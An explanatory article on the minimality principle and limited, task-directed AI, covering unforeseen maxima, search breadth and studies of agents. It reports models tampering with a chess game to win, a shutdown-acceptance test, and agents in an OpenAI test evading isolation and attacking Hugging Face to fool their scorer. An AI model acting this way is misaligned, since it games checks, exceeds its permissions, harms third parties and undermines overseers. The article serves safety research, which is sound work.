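# The minimality principle and limited, task-directed AI

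## What the minimality principle says

The minimality principle is a proposed design rule for the first very capable AI systems. Builders who follow it choose the plan that does the necessary job with the least dangerous thinking from the AI, and then have the AI do as little of that thinking as possible. The rule comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend, and it underlies a family of proposals for deliberately limited AI.

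Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote down the minimality principle in October 2017. His text, *Minimality principle*, is under three hundred words long and also calls the rule the "Principle of Least Everything". He meant it for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across most subjects as people can. The text makes three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others.

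### Power, plans and thoughts

Yudkowsky argues that when people build the first AGI, conditions will be so dangerous that a slightly more powerful system will be slightly more dangerous. He also assumes that other AGIs will follow soon and that one of them may destroy the world about six months later. Building nothing would not prevent this, and neither would building a harmless, idle system. He concludes that the first AGI has to prevent it and that the builders should look for the least dangerous plan that would do so.

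Yudkowsky gives no argument in this text that danger rises steadily with power, and it may not. Danger could stay low over a wide range of capability and then jump. The advice probably still holds in that case, since a builder who doesn't know where the jump lies does better to keep capability low.

Yudkowsky rates the risk of a plan by the cognition it demands, meaning the internal modeling, searching and choosing that the system does before it acts. People usually rate it by the plan's physical steps, such as using explosives, heavy machines or toxic chemicals.

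Suppose that a low-lying city will flood within ten years and the aim is that nobody drowns. One AI could design a sea wall and direct the machines that build it, which would involve blasting, dredging and a real chance that somebody dies on the site. Another could use letters and conversations to persuade the residents to move inland. An ordinary safety review would prefer the persuasion campaign, but Yudkowsky's rule favors the wall. Building the wall takes knowledge of tides, soil and concrete, whereas persuading people who don't want to leave takes detailed models of what each household fears, whom it trusts and which arguments would change its mind. A system with that skill has most of what it would need to manipulate its own operators.

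The same preference appears in a fuller design on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that takes orders and may understand matter and technology extremely well, but that models minds only through a short list of approved models. The restriction would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve itself, and would keep it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations might have experiences of their own. Such a system could outdo every engineer alive and still be "minimal" in the sense meant here, which is that its abilities are limited where the limits make it safer.

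Arbital concedes that the restriction is severe, because an AI that can't study minds is also bad at learning what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a deeper doubt in the comments under the entry. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. He wrote that such a system has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in some other way. The disagreement is over whether the danger comes from particular kinds of thought, in which case removing them helps a lot, or from what the system is trying to achieve, in which case removing them mostly hides the problem.

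The remaining claim applies the rule to the system's own thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the system should use it as few times as possible. Yudkowsky's example is search, which means generating candidate plans and choosing among them by some score. In his example, most routine operations search within a single domain, a bounded subject with its own facts and moves, such as a board game, protein shapes or office politics. The system rarely searches for ways to reach a goal using moves from any domain, and does so only where the programmers can see it. The programmers must give explicit permission each time and check the results before the system continues. Yudkowsky regards these wide searches as dangerous but unavoidable.

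Searches over a wide range of actions are dangerous partly because they include so many plans and partly because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favor the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The standard illustration is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable search over every possible action will find ways of staying on, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of survival. A search limited to routes through the kitchen includes no actions that affect the off switch or the person standing next to it.

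### Not running the search

Builders who worry that an AI's search could produce a harmful plan can try to make the search produce a safe one, or they can prevent the AI from running the search. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends the second approach for limited systems: "don't run the search".

The coffee robot shows how hard it is to design a search that finds the plans its designers want. Suppose the robot has a shutdown button, and its designers add a goal that the button should exist. The search now favors plans in which the button exists and nobody presses it. The designers change the goal so that somebody should press the button whenever the operators want that. Plans that alter what the operators want now score well. The designers add a term for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button, and the best plan becomes one in which the robot first builds a second machine to deliver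 the coffee. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes this sequence of repairs and notes that the underlying reasoning is general enough that it tends to reappear wherever the designers haven't blocked it.

It's no safer to let the search run and count on it finding nothing. To be confident of that, the builders have to close every route in advance, including ones none of them thought of. Arbital gives the example of an AI on an isolated computer that varies its memory accesses until the hardware emits mobile phone signals, then notes that even this route is no longer unforeseen, because a person has written it down. If the search never starts, the builders don't have to anticipate these routes.

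Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* names these approaches. Direction means that the AI's goals in a domain are good, so its search there can safely succeed. Limitation means that the AI doesn't think or act in domains where its makers haven't finished that work. Opposition means that the AI may well search for something harmful and its makers try to stop it from succeeding. Suppose an AI on an isolated network accidentally gets an Internet connection. A well-directed AI does useful things with it. A limited AI does nothing with it, because nobody has approved the Internet as a subject for it to think about. An AI that only the isolation was holding back is no longer contained.

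The minimality principle differs from the security rule it most resembles, the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its job requires. Least privilege limits what a program can access, but not what it computes. An AI agent with read-only rights to a database complies fully with least privilege, yet it could spend its whole run working out how to get write access. Under minimality as Yudkowsky means it, the agent would never consider that question.

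Arbital supports limiting an AI's access as a backup, and compares such limits to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell, but no sound plan for the plant relies on it to save people from a meltdown. Likewise, designers should isolate the AI but work as if it will get Internet access at some unpredictable time.

In practice, though, least privilege has a large advantage because an administrator can read a program's permissions off a list and test them. No comparable list exists of the subjects that a large trained model will avoid, and Arbital acknowledges this about its own proposal. An AI that learns by looking for good explanations will tend to form some representation of a shutdown button if its world contains one, because the best explanation of that world includes the button. How to prevent this is an open problem. A general learner also doesn't have separate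 modules for cars and planes that a designer could set to different strengths.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization LawZero, argues that agency depends on affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes restricting the affordances and goals while letting intelligence grow, on the view that understanding of any depth can be kept separate from preferences about what happens. Yudkowsky's rule would limit the system's thinking as well. If LawZero is right that understanding and preferences can be separated, much of the reason for that extra limit disappears.

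### An AI that takes orders

An AI can do its job with little dangerous thinking only if the job is limited. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AI as one that carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can fulfil with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

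Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to build safely:

- It can ask its users before and during a job, provided that it notices when an order is ambiguous.
- Its makers can limit its power to what the jobs require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Its jobs end. This holds only if the goal stops rewarding further effort once the job is done.
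- Its makers have less to explain to it. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably not as hard as giving it a complete account of what is good.

The sum of these advantages is modest in Arbital's own estimate, which has the problem going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Arbital concedes that task-directed AI has the disadvantage of moral hazard. Once a sovereign is running, it takes no more orders, so the temptation to use it for private ends falls mainly on its developers, at a time when they may not yet hold unusual power. A genie continues to take orders, and whoever gives them faces the temptation each time. The minimality principle doesn't reduce this hazard, because an AI that does exactly what its users ask, with the least dangerous thinking available, will carry out harmful tasks for bad users equally well.

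In an exchange with Yudkowsky under the Arbital entry, Christiano also questioned whether the human in the loop adds much safety. He imagined taking any genie that behaves safely when it consults people and building a copy that consults them only occasionally, and otherwise acts on its predictions of what they would have said. He argued that the copy can fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the original would have failed too, and that most bad predictions about people lead to ordinary, recoverable mistakes. The original, meanwhile, needs a person for every medium-term decision, which soon becomes unworkable.

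Yudkowsky answered that a powerful search for proposals people would approve will find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them, even if the system correctly predicts their approval. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie, but allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in problems the two designs share.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle their disagreement, which depends on how strongly the search optimizes. Christiano pictures a system that imitates sensible instructions, while Yudkowsky pictures one that searches for whatever scores highest. Minimality matters far more for the system Yudkowsky pictures.

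Unexpectedly, he also advised thinking about sovereigns first. In his view, people who begin with genies tend to leave out problems too early. Someone who has listed everything that could go wrong with a sovereign can then check which of those problems a genie really makes easier.

### The smallest system that is enough

"Least dangerous" only has meaning relative to a task, and Yudkowsky has in mind a very large one, called a pivotal act. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines pivotal acts as actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the same entry, researchers have used the term since late 2021 for good events that decide the outcome or greatly raise the chances of a win. In the debate about limited AI, it usually means using an AI once to do something large enough to stop other, unsafe AIs from causing a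 catastrophe.

In one of the wiki's examples, an AI can't model human minds in detail but can build molecular machines. Its operators have it build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers. They then run fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be in a race, since a century of their work would take less than four days.

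The wiki deliberately keeps the definition of a pivotal act strict, because almost any project can claim some indirect benefit. A device that only outputs machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance would be very safe and would help mathematics, but it would not reduce the danger from other AIs. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it would be even safer, and it would not reduce that danger either. On this account, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let its builders leave out the most dangerous abilities. People disagree about whether any such act is possible with narrow thinking.

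About six weeks after Yudkowsky's text, MIRI (2017) published a strategy that calls for a minimal AGI. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To get there, it argued, humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and before that it must end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe within decades. Ending that period would take some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was to use task-directed AGI to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". It said developers should build this AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities, because it expected alignment to be very hard and each further capability to make it harder.

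The phrase "minimal aligned AGI" means an aligned system with minimal capabilities, not one built with minimal work on alignment. Readers evidently misunderstood it, since MIRI added a correction. Developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities minimal.

The strategy also calls for a project with enough of a technological lead to spend time on safety, and for developers who can account for how all the AGI-grade computation in their system is used. A small system makes that accounting easier, which is a practical argument for minimality that doesn't depend on any theory of dangerous thoughts. MIRI believed that no existing project met the strategy's conditions. By late 2020 it had concluded that the research directions it took up in 2017 were progressing too slowly to offer much hope.

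Some critics object to the idea of a pivotal act itself. They argue that safety in complex systems comes mostly from many small improvements, and that the term pushes people toward heroic ones. This is a serious objection to the strategy but a weaker one to the rule about plans, because someone who expects a hundred modest uses of AI to add up to safety can still carry out each one in the way that needs the least dangerous thinking.

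In 2022 Yudkowsky returned to limited AI in a novel he was co-writing online, which includes a list of more than a dozen design principles for a "Thing" that performs one bounded job without destroying the world. Before publishing the list he invited LessWrong readers to write their own. His list covers, among other things, finishable tasks, adequate solutions rather than the best ones, small side effects and an off switch in everything the system builds. One principle, that the system should do most of its searching inside one domain, comes straight from the 2017 text. It is meant to keep the system from reasoning about its operators while it designs a molecular tool. Another, that the system should not model other minds in predictive detail, matches the restriction on Arbital's behaviorist genie. The list contains no proofs or experiments. In the story, the engineers who wrote it haven't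 built the Thing, but worked out the theory in advance in case they ever had to build one in a hurry.

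## How a wider search turns up options nobody foresaw

Arbital's advice not to run a dangerous search assumes that the search is likely to return something bad. This is because a system running such a search carries out whichever plan scores highest, including plans its designers never considered. The designers choose the scoring rule in advance by thinking of some plans and checking that the good ones would score highest. If an unforeseen plan scores highest for a reason they didn't intend, the system carries it out even though nothing has malfunctioned.

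### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a harmless example. Its programmers couldn't predict which moves it would make. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But the programmers knew it would choose moves that led toward winning positions, so they could forecast its results with more confidence than its moves.

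Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to separate predicting a program's moves from predicting whether it will win. A spectator estimates the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that the spectator thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something that the spectator missed.

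Chess engines fit this picture, since their moves are much harder to predict than their wins. Lc0 (2024), an engine project, reported that matches between people and engines have been too one-sided to interest players or spectators for more than 20 years, except when the engine gives up a piece at the start. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves of Leela, the engine that Lc0 develops, with moves that people had played. One strong version agreed with the human players 40% of the time, whether they were rated 1100 or a much stronger 1900, and no version did better than 46%. Choosing a move isn't quite the same as predicting the engine's move, but a weak player who tries to predict a strong one can do little except look for the best move, as Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* notes.

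That essay also has a more everyday example. A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict where the car will end up, but not any single turn. A commenter replied that this isn't strange, since every control system behaves this way. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room at that temperature, though nobody can say exactly when it will turn on the heating. The commenter is right, and the thermostat is also a useful comparison because it can only turn the heating on or off, so its owner knows everything it could ever do.

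Deep Blue had far more options than a thermostat, but all of them were legal chess moves. Its programmers could list the moves available in any position, so it could surprise them only by which one it chose, and the worst any move could do was lose a game. Chess programs operate in one domain by design, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and lack the data and architecture to succeed in others.

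This protection comes more from the closed set of moves than from the simplicity of the game. *Rich domain*, an Alignment Forum entry, calls a domain rich when its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and its known rules don't make it easy to prove that some event can't happen. It ranks domains from least to most rich as logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe between physical players ranks above Go as pure mathematics because a physical player can distract the opponent, bribe the referee or rub out a mark. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the same point with a perfect tic-tac-toe program, which can only draw against a person who knows the game unless it can get online and pay a bystander to punch that person.

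Nobody can list every move available in the real world, and in most real jobs the score is a stand-in for something harder to define, such as a clean house or a healthy patient. In chess, checkmate is winning, so a surprising move that makes checkmate more likely is good for everyone on Deep Blue's side. In most real jobs, a surprising move from a capable system probably still raises the score, but people can't infer from this that it does them any good.

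Yudkowsky has made a similar forecast about superhuman AI in general. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call loss of control the one easy prediction about such systems in their book. Chess gives this limited support, because people can forecast how Deep Blue's games will end by knowing its goal. If they don't know a system's goals, they have to base the forecast on something else, such as instrumental convergence.

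### Unforeseen maxima

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a designer who writes a score, U, and considers several things a system might do. Of these, X gets the highest U, and the designer would also like X, so the designer concludes that a system built to maximize U will do X. But the system can also do X′, which the designer never considered. X′ is much worse by the designer's own standards but gets a higher U than X, so the system does X′. Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum.

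One example comes from a talk that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing its sensory data, meaning its progress in finding shorter descriptions of what it observes. He expected this goal to lead to science, because a scientific law is a short description of many observations, and also to art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, shows it to the AI and then reveals the key. Until the key arrives, the stream looks like noise and the AI can't compress it. Afterwards the whole stream has a very short description, so the gain is enormous. The device can repeat this indefinitely, so the AI would score far higher than any scientist without discovering anything.

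Yudkowsky thinks that people miss such options because, when they imagine what a system might do, they look for things that are good and fairly normal, and encrypting streams of ones is neither. He adds that training a system to learn its score from examples doesn't remove the problem, because a large learned score may also have its maximum somewhere nobody looked, especially after the system becomes more capable.

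A search can turn up harmful options even if nobody intends harm. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* first describes a malicious superintelligence that designs a future to pass a list of human criteria while making it as bad as possible in every other way. It has plenty of room to do so because the criteria are far simpler than a universe. The essay then argues that these terrible futures are possible even without the superintelligence, so a sufficiently broad search through possible futures could still arrive at one.

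### Why the best score is often an extreme one

An unforeseen maximum could in principle be anywhere. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that, for most scores people might write, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme that looks weird to them. He calls this edge instantiation.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. They would be microscopic because a fixed amount of matter makes more faces if each one is smaller, and Hibbard's goal put no limit on their size. Yudkowsky cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Yudkowsky also gives the example of an AI that maximizes human safety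 and reduces human freedom to zero.

Blocking one extreme solution tends to produce another, as happened with the repairs to the coffee robot. An AI whose score rises with the amount of water in a cauldron floods the building. If its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses its 50 kilograms to build small machines that build more machines, and these flood the building.

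Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis and supports it with thought experiments. Mathematics supports part of it. In linear programming, where the score and all the limits are straight-line functions, a best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. But many scores peak at moderate values. A cook who scores soup by taste will find that a moderate amount of salt is best, because too much lowers the score. Extremes appear in whatever the score leaves out, so the strength of the argument depends on how much the score leaves out.

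The wider the search, the more extreme the solutions it can find. A robot that can only choose among routes through a kitchen may take the shortest one, straight across a wet floor that its score ignores, and leave a mess to clean up. A robot that can draw on chemistry, finance and persuasion can find much stranger extreme solutions.

### Counting the plans

The number of possible plans grows quickly when a system can combine moves from more domains. Suppose a domain offers 10 moves and a plan takes 4 steps. A system confined to this domain has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible plans. If the system can combine moves from 5 such domains, it has 50 moves to choose from at each step, and 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6.25 million possible plans. Only 50,000 of these stay inside a single domain, so more than 99% mix domains.

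Suppose also that each plan has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a flaw in the score. The probability that at least one of N plans does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for each plan. This is about 1% for the single domain and 99.8% for the five domains together. If the system could use all five domains but never combine them, the probability would be only about 5%, so nearly all the added risk comes from combining domains.

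Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. The calculation also assumes that flaws are independent of one another and equally likely in every plan, and that the system examines every plan and mixes domains freely. It gives the chance that a flawed plan exists, but such a plan matters only if it scores best. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last two rows give the chance that the system picks a flawed plan, and the others give the chance that it finds at least one.

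| Change to the assumptions | One domain | Five domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99.8% |
| The system can switch domains only once, halfway through a plan | 1% | 22% |
| Flaws come in groups of 1,000 related plans | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| Plans that mix domains are 100 times less likely to be flawed | 1% | 11% |
| The system examines only 10,000 plans, chosen at random | 1% | 1% |
| One flawed plan in ten outscores every sound plan | 0.1% | 46% |
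| Flaws have no effect on scores | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Free mixing is a strong assumption about how general intelligence works. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* discusses the hypothesis that a general system is many narrow problem-solvers joined together. Such a system might use one solver for the first half of a job and another for the second. With 500 options for each half, it would have 250,000 plans, which is 25 times as many as in one domain but far fewer than 6.25 million.

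Real flaws are rarely independent. If a camera judges whether a floor is clean, every plan that ends with something covering the lens exploits the same flaw. When flawed plans share a cause like this, the system is much less likely to find any, because it has fewer separate chances. But the average number of flawed plans stays the same, so in the rare bad case there are a thousand of them, and designers who notice and block one still have 999 left.

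Plans are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Many plans that mix domains make no sense, such as one that starts with a chess opening and continues with a step in baking bread, and these will score badly on almost any task, which lowers the risk. But designers have probably checked plans within a familiar domain more carefully than mixed ones, which would make the mixed ones more dangerous than average.

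In the random sampling row, a system that examines 10,000 random plans from a huge set runs the same risk as one that examines all 10,000 plans in a small set, so width alone adds no risk if the amount of searching stays the same. But capable systems don't sample at random. They concentrate on plans that seem likely to score well, including plans that exploit flaws in the score. So how hard a system searches within a fixed set affects the risk separately from how wide the set is.

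Whether a wider search is more likely to pick a flawed plan depends on how strongly flaws are linked to high scores. If a flaw made no difference to a plan's score, flawed plans would be no more likely than others to come first, and the winner would be flawed one time in a million in either system. Edge instantiation is a reason to think the link is strong, since ignoring most of what people care about leaves more ways to raise a plan's score. But a wider search also adds sound plans, and the best of them may be very good, so a flawed plan needs a higher score to come first.

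By the same arithmetic, testing can mislead designers. If they test the system in only one domain, there is about a 99% chance that the domain contains no flawed plan for them to find. If they then let the system use all five, there is almost certainly a flawed plan that those tests could not have revealed. Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure a context disaster.

### When breadth prevents mistakes

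There is good reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that the rate of flaws stays the same as the system becomes broader. A system that knows more about the world also knows more about what people mean. For example, it has to know something about people to realize that someone who asks for a clean floor doesn't want the camera covered.

Commenting on Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), Christiano proposed treating nearly all the problems of limited AI as learning problems. A person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from this to avoid them. He also passed on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that had to put a block in a slot. The robot positioned the block so that it appeared to be in the slot in the camera images but was really far away. Christiano thought the researchers had then fixed the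 problem by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. He noted that the story doesn't illustrate the full difficulty, but it does show a system with very few possible moves finding an unforeseen maximum, and more information removing it.

In the example above, the five-domain system has 625 times as many plans as the one-domain system. To bring the risk back to 1%, its extra knowledge would have to make flaws 625 times rarer, or one in 625 million plans. That is a large reduction, but it could happen if most flaws come from a few misunderstandings that the same piece of knowledge would correct.

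Knowledge lowers the rate only if it affects the score. People often answer the smiley-face example by saying that a smart AI would know what its designers meant. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes every intelligent system prefers to interpret instructions as intended, whereas most possible scores contain no term for what anyone intended. A system could understand its designers perfectly and still fill space with tiny faces. Christiano's proposal largely avoids this objection because its score is a learned estimate of what the user would approve, which improves with better knowledge of the user. The remaining dispute is whether the errors in that estimate shrink faster than the number of plans grows. The calculation can't settle this, and tests of current agents offer better evidence.

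Narrow systems can also fail because they lack information from outside their domain. The AI that designs a sea wall for a low-lying city, for example, may have information about tides, soil and concrete but none about the river that runs through the city. It may then design a wall that traps the river's water. A person with a general education would have asked where the river goes. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, all the photographs of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photographs of empty forest on cloudy ones. A program that learns only from the photographs may end up detecting bright light. A program that also had information about weather could detect that the pictures fit more than one explanation and ask the user which one they meant.

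According to Arbital, an AI less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches options they find hard to think about, and most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fall in this category. The narrow system's mistakes at least aren't adapted to get past the people checking for them. An engineer who inspects the plans for the sea wall can find the problem with the river. If the search also covered ways of getting plans approved, it might turn up a presentation that leads the engineer to overlook that problem.

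Some people doubt that the surprises will be very great. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that a superhuman system's solutions will probably be ones that people had at least considered, even if their own attempts worked less well. On the other side, Arbital argues that people in the eleventh century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. Even if the sceptical view is right and somebody has already thought of the plan the system chooses, that helps only if the designers thought of it when they wrote the score.

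Much of the disagreement comes from treating breadth as one quantity. A system could use wide knowledge to judge plans while drawing its moves from a single domain. In the example, it would keep its 10,000 plans, with fewer flaws among them. The sea-wall system would know about the river and the people who live beside it, but could only propose walls. This seems to combine the advantages of broad knowledge and a narrow search, but it doesn't address the danger that Yudkowsky sees in detailed knowledge of people. It also requires a way to stop the system from drawing moves from everything it knows, and a general learner doesn't have that separation built in.

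## What tests show when general agents get bounded tasks

Deep Blue could surprise its programmers only by its choice among legal chess moves. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave a similar task to systems with other options. They told several large language models (general systems trained mostly on text) to win against a strong chess engine, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to win by tampering with the game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

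Beating one opponent at one game is a very limited task, but the task defines only what counts as success, not which plans the system will consider. A model that can run commands on a computer has far more plans available than a chess program does. The opposing chess engine also had the goal of winning, but it couldn't have cheated because it searches only chess moves.

The models that tampered without any prompting were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Longer thinking may in itself make a system more likely to do something unexpected, which would support Yudkowsky's advice to have an AI do as little dangerous thinking as possible. The chess study can't isolate this effect, because reasoning models are also trained differently, with rewards for solving problems. Other researchers have varied the amount of reasoning more directly.

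### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that models can reason substantially better when they use more computation while answering, and that smaller models sometimes outperform much larger ones when researchers allocate that computation well.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant statements about probability, and then a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little reasoning, but only 85–90% with a lot. When R1 chose how long to reason and the question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in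 its longest. The reasoning transcripts show models trying to use everything in the prompt.

A second task is relevant to the earlier argument that wider knowledge prevents mistakes. The researchers gave models facts about 500 students and asked them to predict each student's grade. Hours of study predicted grades best. Claude Opus 4 relied on them when it answered at once, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Showing it eight or sixteen other students with their real grades largely corrected this. In this task, evidence about which facts matter helped the model, while reasoning longer about plausible facts without that evidence made its predictions worse.

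Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. When the distractions were computer code, OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 did worse.

In one test, models were asked how they would feel about being unplugged. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. This looks like the coffee robot that resists being switched off so it can finish its task, but o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and R1's barely changed. The test also used multiple-choice questions about an imaginary shutdown, so it didn't measure whether a model would act to prevent one.

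Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time. Four researchers worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system always answers 13, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both are always off by 3, so each has an average squared error of 9. The first system's error is all bias, as it would be for a system that consistently pursued a wrong goal. The second system's answers average 10, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 for the first system to 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a corresponding split for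 probabilities.

The researchers generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, on science questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, which alone could explain this, so they also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers was still more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

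This is weaker support for minimal thinking than it seems. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A builder can control how much reasoning to ask for, whereas an unusually long answer may be a sign that the model's reasoning has already gone wrong. Hägele and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which artificially lengthened reasoning did make answers more variable, so the matter isn't settled. All of these models are also more than a year old.

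Incoherence can also rise without behavior becoming more erratic. If a larger model cuts bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, its total error falls from 18 to 5 and its answers vary less, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. In the researchers' results, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduced variance, as theory predicts. The researchers note that averaging rarely helps an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next. They conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would weaken one of the main reasons for limiting an AI's search, because an inconsistent system is less likely to carry out a harmful plan to the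 end.

However, their tasks had clear right answers. They warn that if a system's makers train it toward a badly specified objective, consistent error could dominate as the system improves. An unforeseen maximum is one such error, and in July 2026 a large group of agents showed how persistent these errors can be.

### Agents that went beyond their assignments

OpenAI ran a security test in which tens of thousands of AI agents each received a program with a known flaw. Each agent had to prove it could exploit the flaw by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI instructed the agents to use only that flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

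About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

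The Decoder had earlier relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to work out the hidden data, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject anything obtained improperly. They attacked another company partly to get around this check. OpenAI hadn't included one, so the agents could have passed by handing in what they had.

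The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw in the program can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. In the earlier calculation, a system would choose a flawed plan only if it outscored every sound plan. No sound plan can pass an impossible task, so any successful cheat scores highest.

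The agents had many different programs to attack, and nobody had given any of them a goal involving Hugging Face. But a way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly all of them. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

Their behavior doesn't fit the "hot mess" picture well. For several days they assigned one another tasks and kept returning to the same aim. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on their shared message board quickly joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their assignments. There was plenty of disorder too, but it affected their methods much more than their goal. Agents crashed their own runs, got into conflicts and never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that METR examined.

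Several features of this test made trouble more likely:

- About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and itself calls highly persistent. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with the filters that block hacking turned off.
- An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them readier to follow requests from one another.
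- Some agents could run for days.

The 1,200 were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine.

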